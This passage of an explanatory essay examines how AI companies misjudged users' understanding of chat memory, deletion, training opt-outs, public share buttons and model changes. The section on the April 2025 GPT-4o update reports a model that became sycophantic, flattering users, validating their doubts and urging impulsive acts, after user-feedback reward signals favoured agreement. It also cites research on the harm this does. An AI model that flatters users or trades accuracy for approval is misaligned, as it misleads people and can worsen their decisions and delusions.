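One exception covers chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Another covers chats that OpenAI must keep for legal or security reasons. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told consumers that the order did not affect their choice about whether their chats could be used for training. Someone who thinks storage and training are the same thing would have found that hard to follow.

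Deleting the saved memory instead would leave the sentence in the chat. To remove the information completely, she has to delete both the memory and the chat, then check the summary, her archived chats, any saved files and any connected apps, such as Gmail. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete it.

She could have avoided much of this by starting a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories. OpenAI doesn't train on these chats while they remain temporary, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. But she had to choose this mode before she knew what she was going to type, so it can't help someone who realises afterwards that she has said too much. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 US users who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten.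 The study recruited only people who'd had this experience, so it can't show how common it is. It does show that people want AI to forget more than the usual kinds of sensitive data, such as health records. Some wanted it to forget accounts of emotionally difficult experiences.

### Everything or nothing

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes about memory. One is the belief that a chatbot learns from every conversation and remembers the user's secrets, and the other is that it remembers nothing and treats each reply in isolation. Engineers often call language models "stateless", which is accurate for a model whose weights stay fixed while people use it, but misleading for a product that stores chats and feeds parts of them back to the model. An engineer who tells a customer that the model doesn't remember anything may be thinking of the weights,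 while the customer is thinking of what the company keeps.

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought memory lasted only as long as one chat. Others thought the company used their conversations to train the model, and one of them worried that the training data would contain personal information from the start. A third group, which tended to have more technical experience, saw memory as a more active process. One participant described a system that extracts important points and puts them in a separate "memory", which is close to how saved memories work. Many said they didn't know how the feature worked, including an AI researcher who had never used it.

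These beliefs lead to different behaviour. A person who thinks memory ends with the chat may open a new one to get a clean start, then be surprised when an old detail reappears. Someone who thinks everything goes into training may withhold information that would have stayed in her own account. The interviews had 18 participants, mostly students and graduates in their twenties, so they can't show how common each belief is. The participants also used several chatbots, and a belief that was wrong about ChatGPT's memory might have been right about another product or an earlier version.

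O'Brien and colleagues studied programming conversations with a chatbot that had no memory between sessions. Some users made the opposite mistake and assumed it remembered earlier sessions. One asked it to repeat an instruction from an earlier session: "I forgot, what was the system message that I passed on to you earlier." The chatbot correctly replied that it kept nothing from one interaction to the next. Another user insisted they had already provided a script, and the chatbot asked for more detail without saying directly that it couldn't see the earlier conversation.

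### When a companion remembers

In an AI companion, a chatbot designed for an ongoing social or romantic relationship, memory can also affect what users think it feels. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, argue that users take being remembered as a sign that they matter to the companion. Among people, this inference is usually sensible, since we tend to remember what we care about and forget the rest. But software that loads a stored file before each session can recall the name of a user's sister as easily as the user's brand of toothpaste.

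The paper distinguishes two kinds of change. Constitutive change alters the thing that does the processing, as experience alters a person's nervous system. Configurative change alters something external that can be read and edited, such as a file of notes. A long relationship with a companion chatbot changes the user in the first way, but normally changes the chatbot only in the second. The user is right that the chatbot now responds to her differently, but according to Fabes and colleagues, she is mistaken to conclude that the encounter has changed the chatbot itself and that it therefore cares about her.

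They illustrate this with a user who opens a second session in which her companion has the same name and personality but none of their shared history. The model is identical in both sessions, yet they predict that she would feel she was talking to someone else. If so, most of what she experiences as the relationship is in the stored text. Even a companion's good-morning message can come from a timer that prompts the model to write one.

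This is a prediction. The paper is conceptual, and Fabes and colleagues acknowledge that little research has tested its ideas directly. They cite a 2026 systematic review by Schneller, Seier and Albert, *Laypersons' perceptions and misconceptions of AI-chatbots*, for the broader point that users often misunderstand AI systems. Many users may also know about the stored notes and feel cared for anyway, in which case explaining the notes to them would change very little. The technical distinction may not last either. Developers can already train a small set of extra weights for each user, and researchers have begun to test systems that update their weights from their own conversations, although this can damage what the model learned earlier.

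When a companion chatbot mentions a user's birthday, the user sees a friend who remembered it, while the developer sees a program retrieving a line of text. The developer might therefore fail to anticipate the user's reaction, but might equally have added the feature because they expected that reaction.

### What people expect deletion to do

Studies of beliefs about storage and training have used larger samples. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least monthly, nearly all past or present ChatGPT users. The researchers showed participants mock-up settings screens modelled on real products and asked what each option would do, and when.

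Most people (76%) expected that deleting their chats would permanently erase them immediately, and another 12% expected it to take days. OpenAI's schedule allows up to 30 days, with the exceptions above. The delay will never matter to many users, but it could matter a great deal to someone who deletes a chat because she is worried about a lawsuit or a security breach.

Participants made a bigger mistake about trained models. About 53% thought deleting their chats would, sooner or later, remove the patterns a model had learned from them, including 32% who thought this would happen immediately. Only 47% gave the correct answer, "never". A company can leave a deleted chat out of future training, but removing its influence from an existing model would generally mean retraining the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning",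 which aims to remove specific information without retraining, but Malki and colleagues found no widespread industrial use of it for language models.

Many people similarly misunderstood what opting out of training does. In the survey, 54% knew that it applied only to the future, 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing. These results may overstate how well ordinary users understand the setting. The researchers added a definition of model training to the start of the survey because some people in a pilot study didn't know what it was, and ordinary users don't get one before they open a settings page.

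Only 28.9% of participants had known that they could opt out, and 15 (7.1%) had done so. Deleting chats was the most common of the eight privacy measures in the survey, at 31%, but many participants misunderstood it.

### Knowing about training

Survey estimates differ on how many users know that companies train on chats. In Malki and colleagues' sample, 76% said they had heard of companies using chat histories to train and improve their models. But in Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), which surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly, only 36% knew that their data could be used to improve a model. 54% didn't know, and 10% believed that it wasn't used. Only 14% knew they could opt out.

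Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, to find their participants, and ran the survey in June and July 2024. Their sample is larger and better for estimating how common a belief is, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. Recognising a general description of what companies do is easier than knowing what happens to your own data. Malki and colleagues also suspect that many of their participants took "training" to mean using data to make an app better, without thinking about a model that might retain the data.

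The answers about concern support that suspicion. Only 9% of participants chose one of the top two levels of concern for training on chat histories. The figure was 30% for training data that stays in a model after the original is deleted, and 42% for a skilled user who forces a chatbot to reveal other people's personal data and chats. Training makes both possible. Some of the difference must come from the more alarming descriptions, since the last involves an attacker and a victim. Still, a developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that users understand training and don't mind it, when many may not have connected it with its consequences.

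What people type is also a poor guide to what they know or accept. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues report a stark disconnect between privacy concerns and behaviour among 300 US ChatGPT users. Some people in Malki and colleagues' survey said they shared more than they wanted to because the answers were too generic to use when they left out personal details.

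Users' confusion about what companies keep predates language models. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers, which record spoken requests. To keep the questions concrete, they based them on randomly chosen recordings from the participants' own devices. Almost half didn't know that the companies kept the recordings permanently and that owners could review them. Only a quarter had reviewed any, and very few had ever deleted one.

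The companies let owners review the recordings, but that did little to help owners who had no reason to look for the option. Chatbot users can at least see their old chats in a list. But the list may mislead them when they delete a chat, because the chat disappears immediately and they can't see what remains elsewhere.

### When silence counts as consent

Under an opt-in rule, a company trains on a person's chats only if she agrees, while under an opt-out rule it trains on them unless she objects. The choice of rule matters most for people who don't know the setting exists, because they stay on the default. If Malki and colleagues' sample is representative, about 71% of users don't know about the setting.

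Until September 2025, the privacy policy of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, allowed training on a user's chats only if the user had "explicitly opted in", according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of AI developers' policies. That August, the company announced that it would start training on chats unless users opted out. OpenAI and Microsoft already did this, and the policies of Google and Meta offered no clear way to object. The companies also tended to write that they "may" use chats, which leaves it unclear whether they do.

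The change could also have misled some well-informed users, since anyone who knew Anthropic's old rule but missed or misread the announcement would have gone on believing that their chats weren't used for training.

Neither a comparison of policies nor the number of Claude users who left training switched on can show how many understood the new choice. Some who left it on may have been happy to help, some may not have cared, and others may have clicked through without reading. Indifference is quite plausible, since 74% of Malki and colleagues' participants were at most slightly concerned about training. But a third of the same sample thought that opting out later would remove what the model had already learned, so some users may agree to training because they expect to be able to undo it, which the company doesn't offer.

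### What the developers expected

Zhang, Malki, Grosse, Malkin and their co-authors surveyed or interviewed users about memory, deletion and training, but did not report asking developers to predict the users' answers.

In Malki and colleagues' survey, 28.9% of users knew about the training opt-out. With the weights from the trivia and picture experiments, the formula for the curse of knowledge predicts that developers would guess between 43% and 63%. A company could collect real guesses from its own staff in an afternoon, before running such a survey.

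Without forecasts, the help pages offer a little evidence against the curse of knowledge. OpenAI's memory page warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the memory summary doesn't include everything. People rarely write such warnings unless they expect some readers to assume the opposite. But the people who write a help page may know this better than those who design the delete button, and they could expect some users to be confused without knowing that half of them are.

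Companies also have a reason not to publicise the opt-out, because chats are useful training data. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 21 of the people who answered the open questions thought companies were deliberately unclear about how they handle data. If those respondents were right, companies may have expected few users to know about the setting.

That explanation doesn't fit every misunderstanding. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT forgot everything between chats, and a user who believes this will keep retyping information that the memory feature was built to store. OpenAI gains nothing from that. It is more plausible that the people who built the feature honestly misjudged what users would understand, although it may also have been too new for many users to notice.

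## Private chats made public through share buttons

In the summer of 2025, strangers could read thousands of personal conversations with ChatGPT and Meta AI because users had pressed buttons that made the chats public. Many of these users seem not to have realised that they were doing this. These cases are more useful than a survey of users alone because both companies commented on what they thought users understood or controlled.

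### The ChatGPT checkbox

A ChatGPT user who pressed "Share" saw a window titled "Public link created". It contained a web address for the chat, a "Copy link" button, and icons for LinkedIn, Reddit and X. An empty checkbox above the address was labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the caption "Allows it to be shown in web searches". The caption was in smaller, greyer type than the label, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*.

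Users who left the box empty got a link that anyone could open but that search engines weren't meant to list. Ticking it let Google and other search engines include the chat in their results. The user had to opt in twice, by sharing the chat and then ticking the box.

The option was only about three months old. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compares archived copies of OpenAI's help page. On 26 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that search engines did not index shared links. By 28 April, it had changed the page to explain that users could allow indexing.

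In July, a journalist searched Google for part of the web address that shared ChatGPT chats have in common and found nearly 4,500 conversations, according to Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations*. In some of them, people described addiction, physical abuse or their sex lives. ChatGPT didn't display their names, but a few had typed enough detail to identify themselves. A researcher then collected a much larger set, which included confidential contracts and many requests for LinkedIn posts, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*.

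Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear". On 31 July, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option. He called the option a short experiment to help people find useful conversations, and said it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to".

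OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently clear" is the closest thing to a forecast in this case, but the company used it only after the trouble had started. Stuckey later conceded that the risk of accidents was too high, without quite admitting that the company had expected fewer accidents. Still, OpenAI had little reason to release an option it expected to withdraw in embarrassment three months later, so an honest misjudgement seems likely.

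Removing the checkbox couldn't delete copies that others had already made. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes shared chats with several companies' chatbots that anyone could read on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. People can still share ChatGPT conversations by link. OpenAI writes in its current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, that it doesn't intend search engines to index these links but that this doesn't make them private.

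### What a reader had to know

In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison listed everything a user would need to understand before the checkbox's label and caption made sense. The first column of the table paraphrases each item on his list, and the second gives a mistake someone could reasonably make without knowing it.

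| What the reader had to know | A possible mistake without it |
|---|---|
| A web address can be impossible to guess and still open for anyone who has it | "The link is public, so the chat must be public already" |
| "Web searches" means Google, Bing and similar services | "This is about the searches ChatGPT does for me" |
| These are search engines that other people use | "This will help me find my own chat later" |
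| Search engines keep indexes that can include or leave out a page | "Google shows everything online anyway" |
| ChatGPT can control whether its pages go into those indexes | "Google decides that, so the box can't matter much" |
| Anyone who finds the page through a search can read the whole chat | "People will still need me to send them the link" |

Professional web developers know all six things and probably don't think of them as knowledge, so they find the caption a complete explanation. Many people find even the first item hard, because they have to imagine a public page that people can't find.

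Some items on the list matter less than others, though. A user can make the right choice without knowing what an index is, provided she understands that strangers may find and read the chat. A label such as "Let strangers find this chat on Google" would make most of the list unnecessary. Listing the knowledge a label requires can therefore help a designer rewrite it, even without data on how many users lack each piece. Willison had no such data, and he made his list after he knew that people had made chats public by mistake, so it shows how confusion could arise but not how often it did.

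### People who could not see the problem

Willison wrote his post partly in reply to people who were baffled that anyone could misread the checkbox, many of them on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In one thread, *Make this chat discoverable*, a commenter asked of the caption, "How can you misunderstand this?" Another thought a large checkbox, off by default, was about as explicit as text could make the option. Others argued that people should simply learn what a web search is.

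But the commenters disagreed about what "public" meant in the window. One assumed it meant that anyone who already knew where something was could open it. Another pointed out that YouTube uses "public" for videos that anyone can find and "unlisted" for videos that people need a link to see, and the first commenter accepted the correction. If a regular on a programmers' forum can misread "public", the title "Public link created" was probably unclear to some other users too.

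The baffled commenters were in much the same position as the students in Loewenstein and colleagues' study who received the clue before watching the flickering pictures. They had read the news, so they knew what the checkbox did before they judged whether its label was clear. Nobody showed the window to a similar group of programmers who hadn't heard the story, so we can't tell how much the news affected the commenters' judgement. Technical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since other people in the same thread, apparently just as technical, found the confusion easy to understand.

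One reply said the critics showed the false consensus effect by assuming that a label they understood must be clear to everybody. That mistake is closer to the curse of knowledge, because it concerns what other people know.

Another commenter had written a program simple enough to install by clicking "Yes" twice, and reported that about 5–10% of people still had trouble. Some admitted to clicking at random, and others complained that there was no video tutorial. The developer concluded that such people were beyond help. That may be reasonable for a free program written in someone's spare time, but ChatGPT was approaching 700 million weekly users, so the same percentages would mean 35 to 70 million people.

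### Meta's public feed

Meta released its stand-alone Meta AI app in late April 2025 with Discover, a public feed of conversations and pictures that people had made with the chatbot. In the launch announcement, Meta (2025) called Discover a place to see how others were using AI and told users that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it".

Chats were private unless the user took two steps to post them. The conversation screen had a small share icon in the top corner, according to Futurism (2025). Pressing it led to a second screen with a button for posting to the feed. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, stressed that users had to press "Share" and then "Post", in remarks The Week (2025) quoted from Business Insider.

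Other parts of the design made public posts more likely. Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private* reports that the app sometimes prompted people to share, and that anyone who wanted to send a chat to a friend had to post it to the public feed first. A user might know she was sharing a chat but think only her friend would see it. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) adds that some people seemed to think "Share" saved the chat privately.

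Journalists found posts about bowel problems, unpaid taxes and a letter to a judge before a criminal sentencing. Futurism found a voice recording more than an hour long. The reporter for 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* could easily connect nearly all of the chats to real people because users logged in with Facebook or Instagram. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* describes one person who had added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. Users in O'Brien and colleagues' study similarly typed commands to clear a session, as though the chatbot could change whatever they asked it to.

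In June, Meta added a warning that began, "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone," and advised people not to share personal or sensitive information. But Engadget found that it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared, and Make Tech Easier's reviewer saw it only sometimes. On 3 July, the Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, called the mandatory warning brief and asked Meta to make it permanent.

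Text conversations became less common in the feed at about the same time. That September, Meta replaced Discover with Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, as *Meta AI funnels AI videos from creators into new ‘Vibes’ feed* reports. Meta now tells users on a help page that only they can see their prompts, but any videos they post to Vibes are public. Users have to delete those videos separately, because deleting every chat in the app doesn't remove them.

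### Vocabulary or habit

By August 2025, people sharing a Meta AI chat could choose between posting it to the public feed "so anyone can see it" and creating a link for specific people. Willison thought this wording was excellent but still considered Meta's design worse than OpenAI's, because some of an app's millions of users will press buttons without reading anything.

The Meta case doesn't cleanly test whether clear wording prevents accidental sharing. If clear wording doesn't prevent it, the list of what users didn't know explains less than it seems to. Willison took his screenshot on 3 August and noted that Meta might have changed the text recently, so users who made the most embarrassing posts, in May and June, may have seen something vaguer. Meta's June warning was also clear, but it didn't always appear, and with fewer text chats in the feed, journalists could no longer easily see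 whether the accidents had stopped.

There is better evidence that users press the share buttons by accident. Make Tech Easier's reviewer, who knew exactly what the buttons did and was writing a guide to avoiding them, admitted to pressing them by mistake. Explaining the word "public" would not have prevented this.

Inattention fits the Meta case better than the ChatGPT case. Someone who hurried through Meta's screens by pressing the obvious buttons could end up with their chat in the feed. Someone who hurried through OpenAI's window would probably have copied the link and left the box empty, which kept the chat out of search results. Hurrying alone therefore doesn't explain why some people ticked the box without meaning to make their chats searchable. Some may tick boxes out of habit, as Willison and Windows Central suggest. Others may have thought that a friend couldn't open the link unless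 the chat was "discoverable", which would be a misunderstanding rather than inattention.

Willison's third suggestion is that people might have read the caption and understood it, but refused to believe it. Hardly anyone who sends a chat to a friend also wants it on Google, so a sensible reader might assume the option meant something else. The security expert Rachel Tobac made a related point about Meta. People had learned from other chatbots that their conversations don't appear in a social feed, so they had no reason to expect one. Meta's staff knew that posts would go to the Discover feed, but a user who had never opened it might not have known it existed.

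The curse of knowledge could plausibly have affected the design in this way, but it is a less convincing explanation of why Meta left the design alone. In early May, a week after the launch, Fast Company's *Meta’s AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen* described posts that revealed private details, including a woman's age and menopausal status. Meta did not reply to the magazine's request for comment. It added its warning about six weeks later, after much wider coverage, and by then it almost certainly knew about the confusion.

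Meta also had a reason to keep posting easy, because a public feed needs a steady supply of posts. When Engadget asked about the accidental posts, a spokesperson replied that the steps were meant to add some friction. Meta may have sincerely believed that two taps were enough and also preferred not to add a third.

### How many were accidents

Nobody outside the companies knows how often users shared chats publicly by mistake. Posts that look accidental, such as one about someone's bowels, attract more attention than recipes shared on purpose. Even a personal chat may have been shared deliberately, since some people choose to post about their illnesses. Fast Company noted that many of the 4,500 ChatGPT conversations contained no personal details, and the users may have wanted others to read them.

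The number of exposed chats also can't show whether most people understood the label. Suppose users opened ChatGPT's sharing window 10 million times and ticked the box by mistake 1% of the time. Those mistakes alone would produce 100,000 searchable chats, about as many as the researcher collected. OpenAI would have been right that nearly everyone understood the label or safely ignored it, but wrong to think that this was good enough. If users opened the window only 200,000 times, 100,000 accidental chats would mean that half of all uses went wrong, and OpenAI would have badly misjudged its users. OpenAI could look up how many times people opened the window and ticked the box, but it would have to ask them what they intended.

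### Links that strangers found in 2026

Similar exposures continued after both companies changed their products. Chats with xAI's chatbot Grok also turned up on Google in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude, some of which reportedly contained home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, notes that Claude had the same kind of problem the year before.

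Claude's chats were private by default, and there was no checkbox for search engines. The sharing screen told users that "anyone with the link" could view the chat but didn't clearly warn them that search engines might list it, according to TechSpot. Anthropic said that users controlled what they shared and that nobody could guess the links. It also said that a chat became searchable only after someone posted its link where a search engine could see it, such as a forum, as Axios reported in *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026).

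A web developer knows that Google can find the link to a shared chat, but a user who sends one to three colleagues probably doesn't, and can't stop one of them from posting it elsewhere. This is a weak example of the curse of knowledge, because Anthropic seems to have tried to keep the pages out of Google and failed. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found that the shared pages carried an instruction not to list them, but the site also told Google's software not to open those pages, so the software never read the instruction. Google can list an address that it finds on another site without opening the page. If Anthropic didn't know its instruction had no effect, it was mistaken about its own website as well as its users.

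Meta had a similar problem that October with Muse, its AI agent. It suspended chat sharing after researchers gained access to 6,800 shared conversations, including internal company documents (Washenko, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, 2026). Each shared chat had its own web address, made up of a descriptive title and a random code that should have made the address impossible to guess. But both parts could appear in searchable records of the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). The researchers could therefore look the addresses up. Even a user who knew everything on Willison's list would have thought those links were safe to send to a colleague.

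## Model changes whose effect on users OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged

A company can replace a chatbot's model, or give the old model new instructions, without changing the interface. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of such changes that went badly. Both companies wrote them after users had complained, so hindsight and a wish to look good may have shaped them. But the accounts describe the tests the companies ran, the results, and the decisions that followed, so they are better evidence of what developers expected than a help page or a checkbox.

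In most of these episodes, the companies underestimated what users would notice or mind. If the curse of knowledge were the main influence, they should mostly have overestimated how many users would notice a change, because they knew what they had changed. The students with a clue made that error with the flickering pictures.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for many ChatGPT users, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

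OpenAI thinks a combination of changes to training was responsible. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to sample prompts, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and such feedback can favour answers that agree with the user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

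OpenAI's review process had four main parts:

1. Offline evaluations scored the model on prepared tasks, such as maths, coding and chat, without real users.
2. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide.
4. An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used it.

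The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No pre-release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The designers didn't mention sycophancy either, but some were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to rely on the users' ratings and release it.

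OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

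OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be "fairly subtle". The company knew what had gone into the update but not how the model would behave once all the changes were combined, so the error can't be a simple case of the curse of knowledge. People who know that an update consists of small adjustments, each of which passed its own test, might reasonably expect a small result.

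The designers knew the product far better than ordinary users did, which seems to have helped them here. But their unease is harder to weigh because OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off. If they say this about most updates, including the ones that turn out well, the remark was a weak warning, and people remember it only because of what happened next.

### Why users' ratings missed the problem

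Several experiments suggest that asking people whether they like a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether it is sycophantic. In the most realistic of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 US participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

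Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used. Many apparently mistook the chatbot's agreement for an impartial opinion.

However, the other chatbot told people they had behaved badly, and the experiments had no neutral version. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, whereas users in OpenAI's test were choosing between a very agreeable model and an older one that was already fairly agreeable.

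Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to that comparison. They asked 200 people to discuss three debatable proposals, such as a standard four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no special instructions, two were told to be sycophantic (one more strongly than the other), and the fourth was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful.

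In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But the human participants gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They didn't rate either of the sycophantic versions significantly differently from the ordinary one.

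That last result is the most relevant to OpenAI, because a company that made its model much more sycophantic and looked only at ratings like these could easily have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. With roughly 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. It also can't show whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing with them or for its tone. And it doesn't explain why OpenAI's test users positively liked the update. That might have had little to do with flattery, since the update also included changes to memory and fresher data.

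People may fail to notice sycophancy even when it makes them worse at a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 novice students who knew the basic concepts two faulty machine-learning programs to fix, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the sycophantic chatbot, yet rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

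The public may have noticed the GPT-4o update within days partly because flattery is easier to spot than agreement. Bo and colleagues designed their chatbots to differ in whether they endorsed mistakes, not in how much they praised the student. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users in online discussions about ChatGPT recognised sycophancy, and that flattering words were one of the signs. Some of these users changed ChatGPT's instructions or ignored the praise, and others moved to a different chatbot.

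Users' reactions probably also changed over time. A compliment can be pleasant once and tiresome by the twentieth time, but a rating of a single answer captures only the first reaction. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The public complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user, because, as with the share button, a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is still a great many people.

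Noticing sycophancy doesn't always protect people from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites studies in which some people who detected sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One participant thought the chatbot was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". The paper also mentions two men whose chats with a chatbot had drawn them into delusions. Both came to suspect that it was flattering them, but their delusions continued.

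### Retiring GPT-4o

Four months after the flattering update, OpenAI upset users by taking GPT-4o away. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-5 was supposed to simplify the product by automatically adjusting how much reasoning it used for each question.

Complaints began almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had built their work around a particular model, while others had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, including one who said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, quotes a user who felt they had lost their "only friend overnight with no warning".

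Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on.

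Altman admitted this wrong prediction more plainly than OpenAI had admitted the one about the share button. But it was a prediction about what users valued, so the curse of knowledge doesn't explain it well. False consensus would explain it better if OpenAI's staff had judged users' attachment to GPT-4o by their own, but nobody has reported how the staff felt about the model. Platformer's columnist found the company's surprise understandable because he had never felt attached to the models himself, and he noted that the industry had long judged new models mainly by test scores.

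OpenAI had some warning that users could become attached to a model. On 2 August, days before the GPT-5 release, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a retired Anthropic model, and some spoke of its influence on their lives. OpenAI had also written in May that one of its biggest lessons from the sycophancy episode was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But it apparently didn't conclude that those people would mind losing the model that had given them the advice.

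GPT-4o's return was temporary. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI had used the earlier complaints to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Other software could still use the model through OpenAI's API. Some ChatGPT users responded by building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

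The 0.1% figure may understate how many users were attached to GPT-4o, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, who had to find it in a settings menu. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people. OpenAI may have been right in August that most people would accept GPT-5, but wrong about how strongly the rest would object.

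### Three bugs that users found first

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Some suspected Anthropic of making them worse deliberately to save computing power. The company denied this and traced the problem to three unrelated bugs.

One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy of Anthropic's report. A routine change on 29 August made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model (InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the same figure). A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes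 made the software discard the most likely next word when choosing which word to write.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as also saying that its privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made examples harder to find. About a month after the first bug appeared, Anthropic used its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), to thank users whose detailed reports had helped it identify the bugs.

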